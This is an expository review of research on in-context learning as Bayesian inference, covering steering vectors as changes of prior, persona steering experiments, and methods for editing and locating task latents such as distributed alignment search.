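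Training can teach a model when order matters. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling the context barely affected a transformer trained for Bayesian prediction, and its outputs stayed close to the exact answer, even though its architecture doesn't enforce exchangeability. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) put each person's earlier trials in 50 random orders and tested models fine-tuned to predict people's choices. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions when people picked the odd one out of three objects, where trial order carries no information, but it did when they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

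## Steering vectors as a change of prior

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations, at a chosen strength, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The strength can take any value, so an experimenter can vary it alongside the number of examples in the prompt and see how the two combine. Bigelow and colleagues did this with personas, consistent sets of attitudes that a model can adopt. They propose that examples add evidence for a persona, while steering changes its prior probability. Both would then shift the persona's log odds, and the two shifts should sum.

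Take a harmless, hypothetical persona that dislikes music. It answers "Yes" when a user asks whether it would say "I'd rather sit in silence than listen to a song", and "No" for "A good concert can make my week". To build a steering vector, an experimenter runs the model on many such questions, some followed by the answer that fits the persona and some by the answer that doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations:

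$$d=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x\in D_{c'}}h(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of text $x$ in one layer, $D_c$ contains the texts with fitting answers, and $D_{c'}$ contains the others. Steering adds $m\,d$ to an activation $h$, where $m$ is the strength. At $m=1$ the shift equals the difference between the two sets' mean activations, and a negative $m$ steers away from the persona.

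### The log-odds model

Write $c$ for the persona, $c'$ for every alternative to it, and $x$ for a prompt with $N$ examples. The log odds of the persona, and the probability that corresponds to them, are

$$L=\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)},\qquad P(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

As with the two coins, $L$ is the log prior odds plus the evidence from the examples. Positive values favour the persona. (Some of the paper's own equations have the opposite sign.)

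In the persona experiments, every example shows the persona's answer. Suppose each answer that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. The examples then never count against $c$ and always count against $c'$, so the evidence grows in proportion to $N$. Language models learn more slowly than that. In long prompts, the avoidable part of the loss on the $n$-th example falls roughly as $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Adding this up over the examples gives

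$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

which Bigelow and colleagues use as the evidence term. Setting $\alpha=0$ would restore the Bayesian rate.

The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, the log odds are a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot h$, plus a constant. Adding $m\,d$ to the activations changes this sum by $m\,(w\cdot d)$, whatever the prompt says. With $a=w\cdot d$ and $b$ for the log odds before any steering or examples, the full model is

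$$L=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The model also assumes that the persona always gives its own answer and the alternative never gives that answer, so the probability of the persona's answer is $P(c\mid x)$.

The answer becomes more likely than not when $L$ passes zero. The number of examples at which this happens, the crossover point, is

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

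as long as $a\,m+b$ is negative. For the persona that dislikes music, suppose that $a=2$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the crossover is at $4^2=16$ examples. The table shows the predicted probability of the persona's answer at three strengths.

| Strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 36 |
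| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 4 |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log odds in every column. At 16 examples this raises the probability by 0.38, but at 64 it has almost no visible effect. A small change in either control can therefore flip the model's behavior near the crossover but have little effect far from it. Because evidence is discounted, the number of examples that one unit of steering replaces depends on the starting strength. Going from −1 to 0 replaces 20 examples, while going from 0 to 1 replaces only 12. With $\alpha=0$, each unit would replace the same number.

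Calling $a\,m$ a change of prior is an interpretation, because the derivation shows only that the term doesn't depend on the prompt. One extra example of fixed weight would add the same constant, and so would directly biasing the answer.

### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Three covered the "dark triad" traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the rest. They tested 25 different numbers of examples per prompt, up to 128. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they sampled 100 sequences of examples, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer.

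They first tried steering at every second layer. It worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the main model), layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. They don't state which token positions they edited. The software library they used, steering-vectors, adds the vector at every input token by default, according to the *Advanced usage* page of its documentation. If they kept that default, the edit was repeated throughout the examples, so the experiment can't show whether an edited belief would persist without repeated edits.

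Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona, using 29 strengths between −3 and 3. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the results at those strengths. In Llama, the predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. The figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

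The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the models already tended towards, such as being interested in science. It was 0.96 for a task without personas, in which the examples permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

These correlations are a fairly lenient test of additivity. Most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fit, and many of the measured probabilities are on a plateau near 1, where any rising S-shaped surface would fit well. A stricter test would add a term proportional to $m\,N^{1-\alpha}$, which would make the effect of steering depend on the number of examples, and check whether its coefficient is zero.

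Independent work supports parts of the model. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered the same Gemma and Qwen models at the same layers, using the psychopathy questions and open-ended writing tasks. At small steering strengths, the log odds of an answer with the target trait over one without it changed roughly linearly with the strength. At larger strengths, the curve bent and then flattened. Changing the models' weights instead of their activations gave curves of much the same shape.

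That similarity makes the linear part less informative about beliefs. Almost any smooth response looks linear when the change is small enough, whatever its mechanism. Additivity across prompts with different numbers of examples is a more specific prediction, but Xu and colleagues' curves don't test it.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same crossover formula, without the steering term, for models that infer the structure of a graph from their prompt. In this setting, the starting log odds are lower for more complex structures, so the model needs more context to infer them.

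### A belief about the persona or a push on the answer

Additive log odds are also what one would expect if steering acted directly on the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified language model in which steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{mM(z)}$ and then rescales the results. ($M(z)$ measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept.) The log odds of "Yes" against "No" therefore shift by

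$$m\,[M(\text{Yes})-M(\text{No})]$$

in every context. This is exactly additive, yet the simplified model contains no belief about a persona.

Some steering appears to work this way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) passes the steering vector directly through a model's final map to logits and measures how strongly the vector favours the target token. Across five models, this measure predicted which concepts could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. It also predicted which layers worked best, though less consistently.

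The balanced statements rule out the simplest version of this explanation for the persona results. Suppose a model gives the persona's answer half the time and steering adds 2 to the log odds of "Yes". The probability of the persona's answer rises to 0.88 for statements the persona would endorse and falls to 0.12 for the others. The average stays at 0.50, so a push towards one word can't produce the rise that Bigelow and colleagues measured.

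Bigelow and colleagues steered at layer 12, which is also evidence against the idea that steering just makes one word more likely. Yan and colleagues examined Llama's hidden states at the final question, after up to 128 examples of the psychopathy persona. At layer 12, the states for all the questions moved towards the same endpoint, whether the persona's answer was "Yes" or "No". At the last layer, the states for "Yes" and "No" questions separated along the direction of the upcoming answer.

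But the vector could still push the model towards whichever answer fits the persona by changing how it evaluates the statement in the question. The log-odds model can't separate this from a change of prior. It assumes that the persona always gives its own answer and the alternative never does, so the log odds of the answer equal those of the persona. Both explanations therefore predict the same results at every steering strength and number of examples, and even a perfect fit wouldn't favour either.

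Statements that the personas don't always answer the same way would distinguish a change in the persona's prior from a direct change in the log odds of the answer. Suppose the persona that dislikes music would say "Yes" to a statement with probability 0.70, and the model's default persona with probability 0.20. If the first persona has probability 0.12, the model should say "Yes" with probability 0.26. Adding 2 to the persona's log odds raises its probability to 0.50, and the probability of "Yes" to 0.45. Adding 2 to the log odds of "Yes" itself would give 0.72, which is higher than the 0.70 expected even if the persona were certain. A statement that both personas endorse equally often would be an even simpler test, because a change of prior shouldn't affect the answer.

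Another approach is to change what the model has to do after the edit. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model's next state followed from the edited bit in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed accordingly, which a push towards a fixed answer couldn't achieve.

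Function vectors did much worse in the same study's tests. For each of two models, Shih and colleagues chose a task on which a vector worked well, past tenses in Qwen and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for correct and shuffled examples, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. At full length, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the correct states from that layer onwards. When shortened to the length of the typical difference, both produced less than 2%.

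They also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again a few layers later. The task-specific effect disappeared, so the intervening layers hadn't converted the vector into a lasting task state. When they kept the task and remapped the output labels, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match, and part of it stayed tied to the original word.

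It isn't clear how far this applies to personas. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, a strength of 1 is by construction the natural average difference at the position where they measured it, so their vectors aren't oversized in the same way. Reversing the meaning of "Yes" and "No" in the persona questions would test this directly.

### Does a steered belief respond properly to new evidence?

A prediction alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the predicted chance of another head is (48 + 1)/(64 + 2) = 0.74. After 2 heads in 2 tosses, it is almost the same, 0.75. But if the next 16 tosses contain only 4 heads, the first prediction falls to 0.65 and the second to 0.35.

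Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this difference to test how firmly a language model holds a belief. They give the model a record of coin tosses, a summary of the counts or another source of information, then add the same new tosses in every case and measure how far the prediction moves. From this they calculate a weight, the number of new observations that the old belief is worth:

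$$\text{weight}=\text{number of new tosses}\times\frac{\text{effect of the old proportion of heads}}{\text{effect of the new proportion of heads}}.$$

Both effects are slopes from a regression of the final prediction. For an exact Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior, the weight equals the number of tosses the old belief is based on.

One of the sources was a steering vector, the average difference between the activations for records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads. Adding it to the activations for one record could make the model predict what it would have predicted from a different record. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses then undid the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length about a library did not, so the effect disappeared because of the new evidence and not simply because of the extra distance in the text.

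Li and colleagues conclude that these models store an answer without the evidence for it, and recompute their confidence in it from the text. A steered answer has no supporting text. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the effect of steering persisted. Three quarters of that model's layers replace attention over earlier positions with a recurrent state that passes from one position to the next, and this state may have carried the edit forward.

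The result doesn't directly contradict the log-odds model, because new evidence should overwhelm a weak prior and the coin has a continuous range of possible biases, not two competing concepts. But it shows that the right prediction isn't enough to establish that steering has changed a prior. The persona experiments would need a comparable test, in which the vector is added once, before the examples, and further examples follow.

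Ordinary records also counted for less than they should. Across nine models, 64 tosses in a written record had only as much effect as 20 to 53 new ones. In the persona experiments, each additional example adds less than the one before. A model that gradually discounted old examples would show both patterns, because its total evidence would grow more and more slowly and new observations would outweigh old ones.

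### Where the model of steering falls short

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages over prompts, and note that it describes the averages better than it describes the raw data. As with the coins, averages can't rule out hard selection, since a language model that adopts the persona fully in half the prompts and not at all in the rest would also average 0.50 at the crossover.

Averaging probabilities across prompts can also make additive effects look smaller than they are. Two prompts with log odds of −3 and 3 have an average probability of 0.50. Adding 2 to both log odds gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.99, which average 0.63. The log odds of the average probability have risen by only 0.54. A precise test of additivity therefore has to compare the log odds prompt by prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures steering for each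 prompt, with and without the vector, and counts the prompts that move in the wrong direction.

Very strong steering breaks the pattern. The average probability of the persona's answer returned to about 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt, whereas a large enough change of prior should bring it close to 1 or 0 and hold it there. Since half the statements call for "Yes", a model that always gave the same answer would also score 0.5, so the average doesn't show whether the model became indifferent or repeated one word. The breakdown began at different strengths for different personas. Xu and colleagues similarly found that generated text became less coherent and less relevant as steering strength increased.

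Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model might represent beliefs nonlinearly, might not represent these personas at all, or might need a different kind of vector. Yan and colleagues found clear task directions in the same model for word tasks such as antonyms and translation, so it does represent at least some tasks linearly.

Another result is harder to reconcile with a single belief direction. Bigelow and colleagues computed vectors from prompts that already contained examples of the psychopathy persona. If examples and steering moved the state along the same direction, these vectors should have worked at least as well as the original vector at the same length. They were weaker, and their direction changed sharply once the prompts included one example. Bigelow and colleagues do not explain why.

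The model also treats each persona as one side of a binary choice, so it can't predict where the remaining probability goes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied several concepts at once by having Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after every sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. If the six emotions were mutually exclusive hypotheses, raising the prior of one should lower all the others. But a story can be both sad and angry, so the higher anger ratings might reflect a reasonable belief that the two tend to occur together.

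The result also depended on the type of vector. Editing a single layer with vectors from a linear probe had little effect because later layers corrected the change, so the edit had to cover seven layers at once. Difference-of-means vectors for the same concept worked at a single layer, and the change persisted through the later layers.

### The weight on a persona as evidence accumulates

Yan and colleagues looked for the belief in the hidden states without intervening on them. Each prompt listed up to 128 statements from one of three personas (psychopathy, agreeableness or an interest in science) and ended with "Another statement about myself:". For each persona, they averaged the hidden states at the end of three long prompts to get a task vector. They then expressed the hidden state for every new prompt as a combination of the three vectors, with weights that summed to one but could be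 negative.

The table shows results for psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 6, averaged over three sequences of statements. The last row gives the share of variation in the hidden state that the combination explains.

| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the right persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

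The other personas showed the same pattern, though the final weight for an interest in science was 1.04, slightly above the maximum probability of 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

The two ends of this trajectory are weak evidence about inference. The weight starts at one third because the three prompts are identical before any statements appear. It should end near 1 because Yan and colleagues built the task vectors from prompts of the same kind and length. The values in between are more informative, and they rise slowly. If each statement were only twice as likely under the right persona as under either of the others, the posterior would reach 0.89 after four statements and practically 1 after 16. The measured weights were 0.50 after four statements and 0.60 after 16. In short prompts, the three vectors also explain so little of the hidden state that the weights hardly describe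 it.

Mixed prompts are a better test. When Yan and colleagues combined statements from the psychopathy and science personas in prompts of 32 statements, the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the statements (correlation 0.985). If each statement again favors its own persona by a factor of two, a posterior over single personas would give a persona with 8 of the 32 statements a probability below 0.0001. The weights therefore behave more like an average over the statements, or an estimate of the mixture, than like a belief about which one persona wrote them all.

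Yan and colleagues also used Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no format with five personas. The weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 in Llama, and its correlation with the log odds of the persona's answer was 0.92 across the different numbers of examples. But two quantities that both rise with the number of examples will usually correlate, even if neither depends on the other. They note that steering along the persona vectors remains to be done, so it's unknown whether setting a persona's weight to 0.6, for example, would change the model's answers to match.

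## Editing a continuous task parameter

Personas and word tasks are discrete, but many task latents are continuous numbers, such as the slope of a line or an amount added to every input. Edits to these numbers can be checked precisely because each new value determines how much every prediction should change. If a model has inferred the rule y = 2x and an experimenter edits the inferred slope to 3, the model's answer should rise from 1 to 1.5 for x = 0.5, and from 4 to 6 for x = 2.

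Two studies seem to disagree about whether transformers have a latent that can be edited like this. One succeeded in editing the latent only in a model with a special architecture, while the other smoothly changed a number inside small standard transformers.

### A transformer with a bottleneck

In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) compared two designs. Both take 16 to 128 examples and one query, and both learn from scratch to predict the query's output. The ordinary design is an eight-layer transformer in which the query can attend to every example, so it could copy the outputs of similar examples without using the task latent. In the other design, a four-layer transformer compresses the examples into a bottleneck, a single vector of fixed size, and a second network predicts from only that vector and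 the query.

The tasks included regression on lines, sums of sine waves and functions computed by small random networks. They also included classification tasks, pattern puzzles from IQ tests, and a game called Alchemy in which potions transform stones according to hidden rules.

The bottleneck didn't help the model generalize, although Mittal and colleagues had expected it to. The ordinary design did slightly better on queries like those in training. When they drew the queries from a distribution three times as wide, both designs got much worse at regression, and the ordinary one again did slightly better.

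For most tasks, a linear readout accurately recovered the right latent from the bottleneck, although the model had not been explicitly trained to encode it. Adding a training signal for the latent barely improved the predictions. The weak part was the second network. When Mittal and colleagues replaced it with the true function (for linear regression, multiplying the query by the inferred weights), most of the errors outside the training range disappeared. The exception was regression on small random networks, where they suspect that the latent is too hard to infer.

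As in Han and colleagues' experiments, the model could identify a task without being able to carry it out, in this case on unfamiliar queries. An edit that changes the slope to 3 may therefore work and still be followed by a wrong answer on a query far outside the training range. It is fairer to compare that answer with the one the same model gives without the edit, when its examples have a slope of 3.

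### Searching for a latent to edit

Mittal and colleagues tried to edit the latent with distributed alignment search to find out whether the models use it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to handle variables that may be spread over many neurons.

They illustrate it with a network that computes "p and q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

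$$h_1=0.94\,p-0.34\,q,\qquad h_2=0.34\,p+0.94\,q.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. In this example, the base input has p false and q true, and the source input has both true. Copying p from the source should change the answer to "true". But copying the neuron $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", because the rotation spreads p across both neurons. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and then rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

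In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it by gradient descent. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states for the base and the source, the edited state is

$$h'=h_b+PP^\top(h_s-h_b),$$

where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length one. Training adjusts $P$ until the network's output after the swap matches what the hypothesized algorithm would give.

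A perfect score doesn't fully establish which variable a subspace holds. In a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", the search found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for the entailment relation. Closer examination showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, and that later layers worked out the relation from them. A subspace that behaves like a posterior could likewise hold counts from which later layers compute the posterior.

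Mittal and colleagues ran the search on Alchemy, whose latent has three parts: a graph of possible transformations and two maps from the visible stones and potions to their hidden properties. For each part, they learned a ten-dimensional subspace from pairs of contexts that differed only in that part, then tested it on held-out pairs. The swaps produced predictions that fit the changed rule in the bottleneck but not in the ordinary transformer.

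The design guarantees some of the success. Replacing the whole bottleneck vector with one from another context has to give that context's prediction, because the second network has no other information. The informative result is that editing ten dimensions could change one rule and leave the other two alone, which is a form of specificity. Alchemy's latents are also discrete, and for the continuous tasks, Mittal and colleagues decoded the latent but did not edit it.

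### An unknown offset and an unknown radius

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, edited numerical latents in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. In one task, every example adds the same unknown whole number k to its input. After "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the answer is 6, because k is 4. The values of k used in training started at 1 and were three apart.

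They located the latent with linear probes at the last position. The offset became decodable in the output of the second layer's attention, but the answer became decodable only after the MLP that follows it. For each offset, they averaged that attention output over 200 sequences and used the average as a task vector.

In a second task, the model receives points on a circle centred on the origin and predicts the next one. The radius (between 1 and 4), direction and step sizes all vary. A third task uses rectangles with two unknown side lengths. The table shows how much of the variation among task vectors the top few directions capture.

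| Latent | Number of tasks in training | Directions | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 4, 8 or 16 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| Offset, one apart | 32 | 2 | 84.5% |
| Offset, one apart | 32 | 3 | 96.1% |
| Radius | 16 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Radius | 32 | 2 | 96.4% |
| Radius | 64 | 2 | 93.7% |
| Sides of a rectangle | 32 | 2 | 92.0% |

With up to 16 offsets, the vectors lie on a straight line in order of offset size. The vectors for the radii are also in order of size, but they lie along a curve in two dimensions.

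Hong and colleagues then steered the model with blends of the vectors for the smallest and largest values,

$$(1-\beta)\,t_{\min}+\beta\,t_{\max}.$$

If the offsets run from 1 to 10, a blend with β = 1/3 should make the model add 4. The answer for the intermediate offset was usually the model's top prediction, and it was among the top three almost 100% of the time. For circles, the predicted point's distance from the origin was closer to the intermediate radius than to either original radius.

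The task vectors don't lie on a straight line for every task. With 32 offsets spaced one apart, the model reached only about 90% accuracy, and its task vectors formed a small helix with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, and that removing the helix dimensions hurt performance roughly as much as removing the whole layer. A straight line between two points on a helix passes through states that no offset produces, so linear interpolation might fail there even if the model uses the offset.

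### Swapping the country in a two-step question

The same study also edited a discrete latent in a large pretrained model, Gemma-2-27B. The correct completion of a prompt such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," is the capital of the country that contains Oshawa. The prompt never mentions that country, so the question is whether the model infers it as an intermediate step.

Hong and colleagues patched one group of two attention heads, at the last token, from a prompt that pairs universities with their countries' calling codes into a prompt that pairs cities with capitals. If those heads carry the country, the model should name the capital of the university's country, which is not the answer to either prompt. With 20 examples in each prompt, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's answers before the patch. Afterward, it ranked in the top ten at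 least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time.

The patch changed the country but not the type of answer. Direct transfer of the answer can't explain this, because the source prompt called for a number, and Hong and colleagues confirmed that the model gives the capital very little probability there. The edit was incomplete, though. Multiplying the patched activations by about 2 often improved the results, and the same heads had much less effect in prompts with only two examples. The experiment also leaves the inferred task unchanged, because the country belongs to the query, while the rule "give the capital" applies to all the examples.

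### Why one search failed

Differences in architecture could account for much of the contrast between the two studies. In Hong and colleagues' two-layer models, the last position can attend to the examples only twice, so the second attention layer is nearly a bottleneck by default. Mittal and colleagues' ordinary transformer has eight layers, and information about the rules can stay spread over up to 128 examples. An edit in one place leaves the rest of that information intact, and the query can still attend to it.

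The result also depends on which part of the model is searched, which Mittal and colleagues don't specify for the ordinary transformer. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model can complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". To do this, it keeps track of which name came first. A search for a single direction that carries this information succeeded in about 70% of swaps in the residual stream after one of the layers. In any single attention head of that layer, it succeeded in 0%, because the information was distributed across several heads. Searching only individual heads would have suggested that the variable didn't exist.

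The tasks differed as well. Hong and colleagues moved the only latent in a family of at most 16 offsets or 64 radii, and only had to show that the output moved to the right place. Alchemy has 167,424 combinations of rules, and the models trained on about 67,000 of them. The search there had to change one rule without disturbing the others. The number of tasks in training may also affect whether a model forms a task latent at all. Hong and colleagues didn't run a comparable search on Alchemy, so we can't tell which of these differences matters most. I would put the most weight on architecture, because the rules were the same for the bottleneck and the ordinary model.

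### Subspaces that create their own effect

A successful search can also mislead, because a learned subspace can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore x, which comes entirely from the third value. The first value also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

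The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in activations from a run with input 5.

| Part replaced | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as replacing the third value, even though replacing the first and second values together does nothing. Patching along this direction uses the difference between the inputs in the first value to change the second, which is normally inactive.

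Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They searched for the order of the names in a perceptron layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The layer has 3,072 hidden values but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything downstream. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such functionally irrelevant activity the behavioral null-space. The table shows how much of the model's logit preference for the right name each patch removed and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

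| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Perceptron: same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Perceptron: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

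In the perceptron, most of the effect disappears without the inert part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking the result by other means.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that these are ordinary facts about distributed representations. They point out that even a direction everyone accepts can fail the test for inert parts. In the small network, the third value is the right one to patch, yet removing its inert part lowers the output from 5 to 1.8. However, this calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also passes the test, so this network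 can't show whether the test is a good one.

One objection to the GPT-2 result is that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this, arguing that several components usually share a task, so a component whose edit removes half of the preference is important. For a test of Bayesian inference, the change in preference matters more than the share of answers switched. The edit removes 46.7% of an average preference of 3.5 logits, which lowers the probability of the correct name, relative to the other name, from 0.97 to about 0.87.

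Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall, which learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can easily overfit one pair. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because it tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

More recent work traces much of the problem to how the search is trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned directions with whole-state patching, which involves no learning. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

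$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta),$$

and over a full set of perpendicular directions these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. In the small network, the misleading direction contributes +4, its partner (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third value contributes the +4 that the network really uses.

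Training objectives that reward a larger effect favor directions of this kind. With the usual objective, alignment search produced larger effects than whole-state patching at most of the sites Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside the models. Most of this excess disappeared when only the objective was changed, to target the effect the network itself produces. Even patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole state.

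If the search trains a subspace to produce the Bayesian posterior predictive, a good match on similar edits may reflect the training objective. Testing predictions the search didn't train on, such as the model's response to another example, and comparing the results with whole-state patching would give stronger evidence.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report useful controls of another kind in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. In Llama-3-8B, they patched activations from intact prompts into corrupted ones within a subspace of about 70 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Patching all the remaining dimensions restored none, and patching random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

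The objection weakens these two studies only a little. Hong and colleagues averaged the model's own states, without training a subspace to change the output. Mittal and colleagues did train one, but they did so in a true bottleneck and used held-out tests. The objection even slightly strengthens their negative result, because they found nothing in the ordinary transformer, at least where they looked, despite using a method that tends to find too much.

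### A value or a distribution

Moving k from 4 to 7 shows that a model uses an estimate of k, but not that it represents how uncertain that estimate is. In Hong and colleagues' tasks, the exact posterior puts all its weight on one value after a single example, so there is no uncertainty to represent. A pair such as "5, 9" fixes the offset, and one point fixes the radius because the circle's centre is known.

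The interpolation result also differs from what an edit of the posterior should do. Suppose the posterior gives "add 1" a weight of 2/3 and "add 10" a weight of 1/3. For an input of 20, a Bayesian predictor should give 21 a probability of 2/3, 30 a probability of 1/3, and 24 a probability of zero. Blending the two task vectors in those proportions instead makes 24 the likely answer, because the blend acts as an average of the two offsets rather than a mixture of the two tasks' predictions. Since the vectors lie almost exactly on a line, the blend is nearly identical to the vector for "add 4", which leaves later layers little basis for treating the two differently.

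In regression, even a fully Bayesian model may give no sign of its uncertainty. Tang and colleagues note the standard result that, with normally distributed weights and noise, the best single prediction depends only on the mean of the posterior. For one unknown slope with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 1, the posterior mean and variance are

$$m=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{1+\sum_i x_i^2},\qquad v=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

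One example with x = 1 and y = 3 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5. Nine examples with x = 1 and y values that sum to 15 give the same mean but a variance of 0.1. Both contexts lead to a prediction of 3 for x = 2. A model trained to minimize squared error, as Mittal and colleagues' regression models are, outputs only that prediction.

If an experimenter raises the mean to 2.5 in both cases and leaves the variance alone, the prediction for x = 2 should rise to 5 in both. If the next example has x = 1 and y = 4, the mean should then move to (2 × 2.5 + 4)/3 = 3.0 after the short context, but only to (10 × 2.5 + 4)/11 = 2.64 after the long one. Editing only the variance should leave the current prediction unchanged but alter how far the next example moves it. Neither Mittal and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tried either edit.

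Uncertainty is easier to edit when there are only a few possible tasks and their vectors don't lie on a line. If three task vectors form the corners of a triangle, as Yan and colleagues found for three known regression tasks, each combination of weights on the tasks corresponds to a different point inside the triangle.

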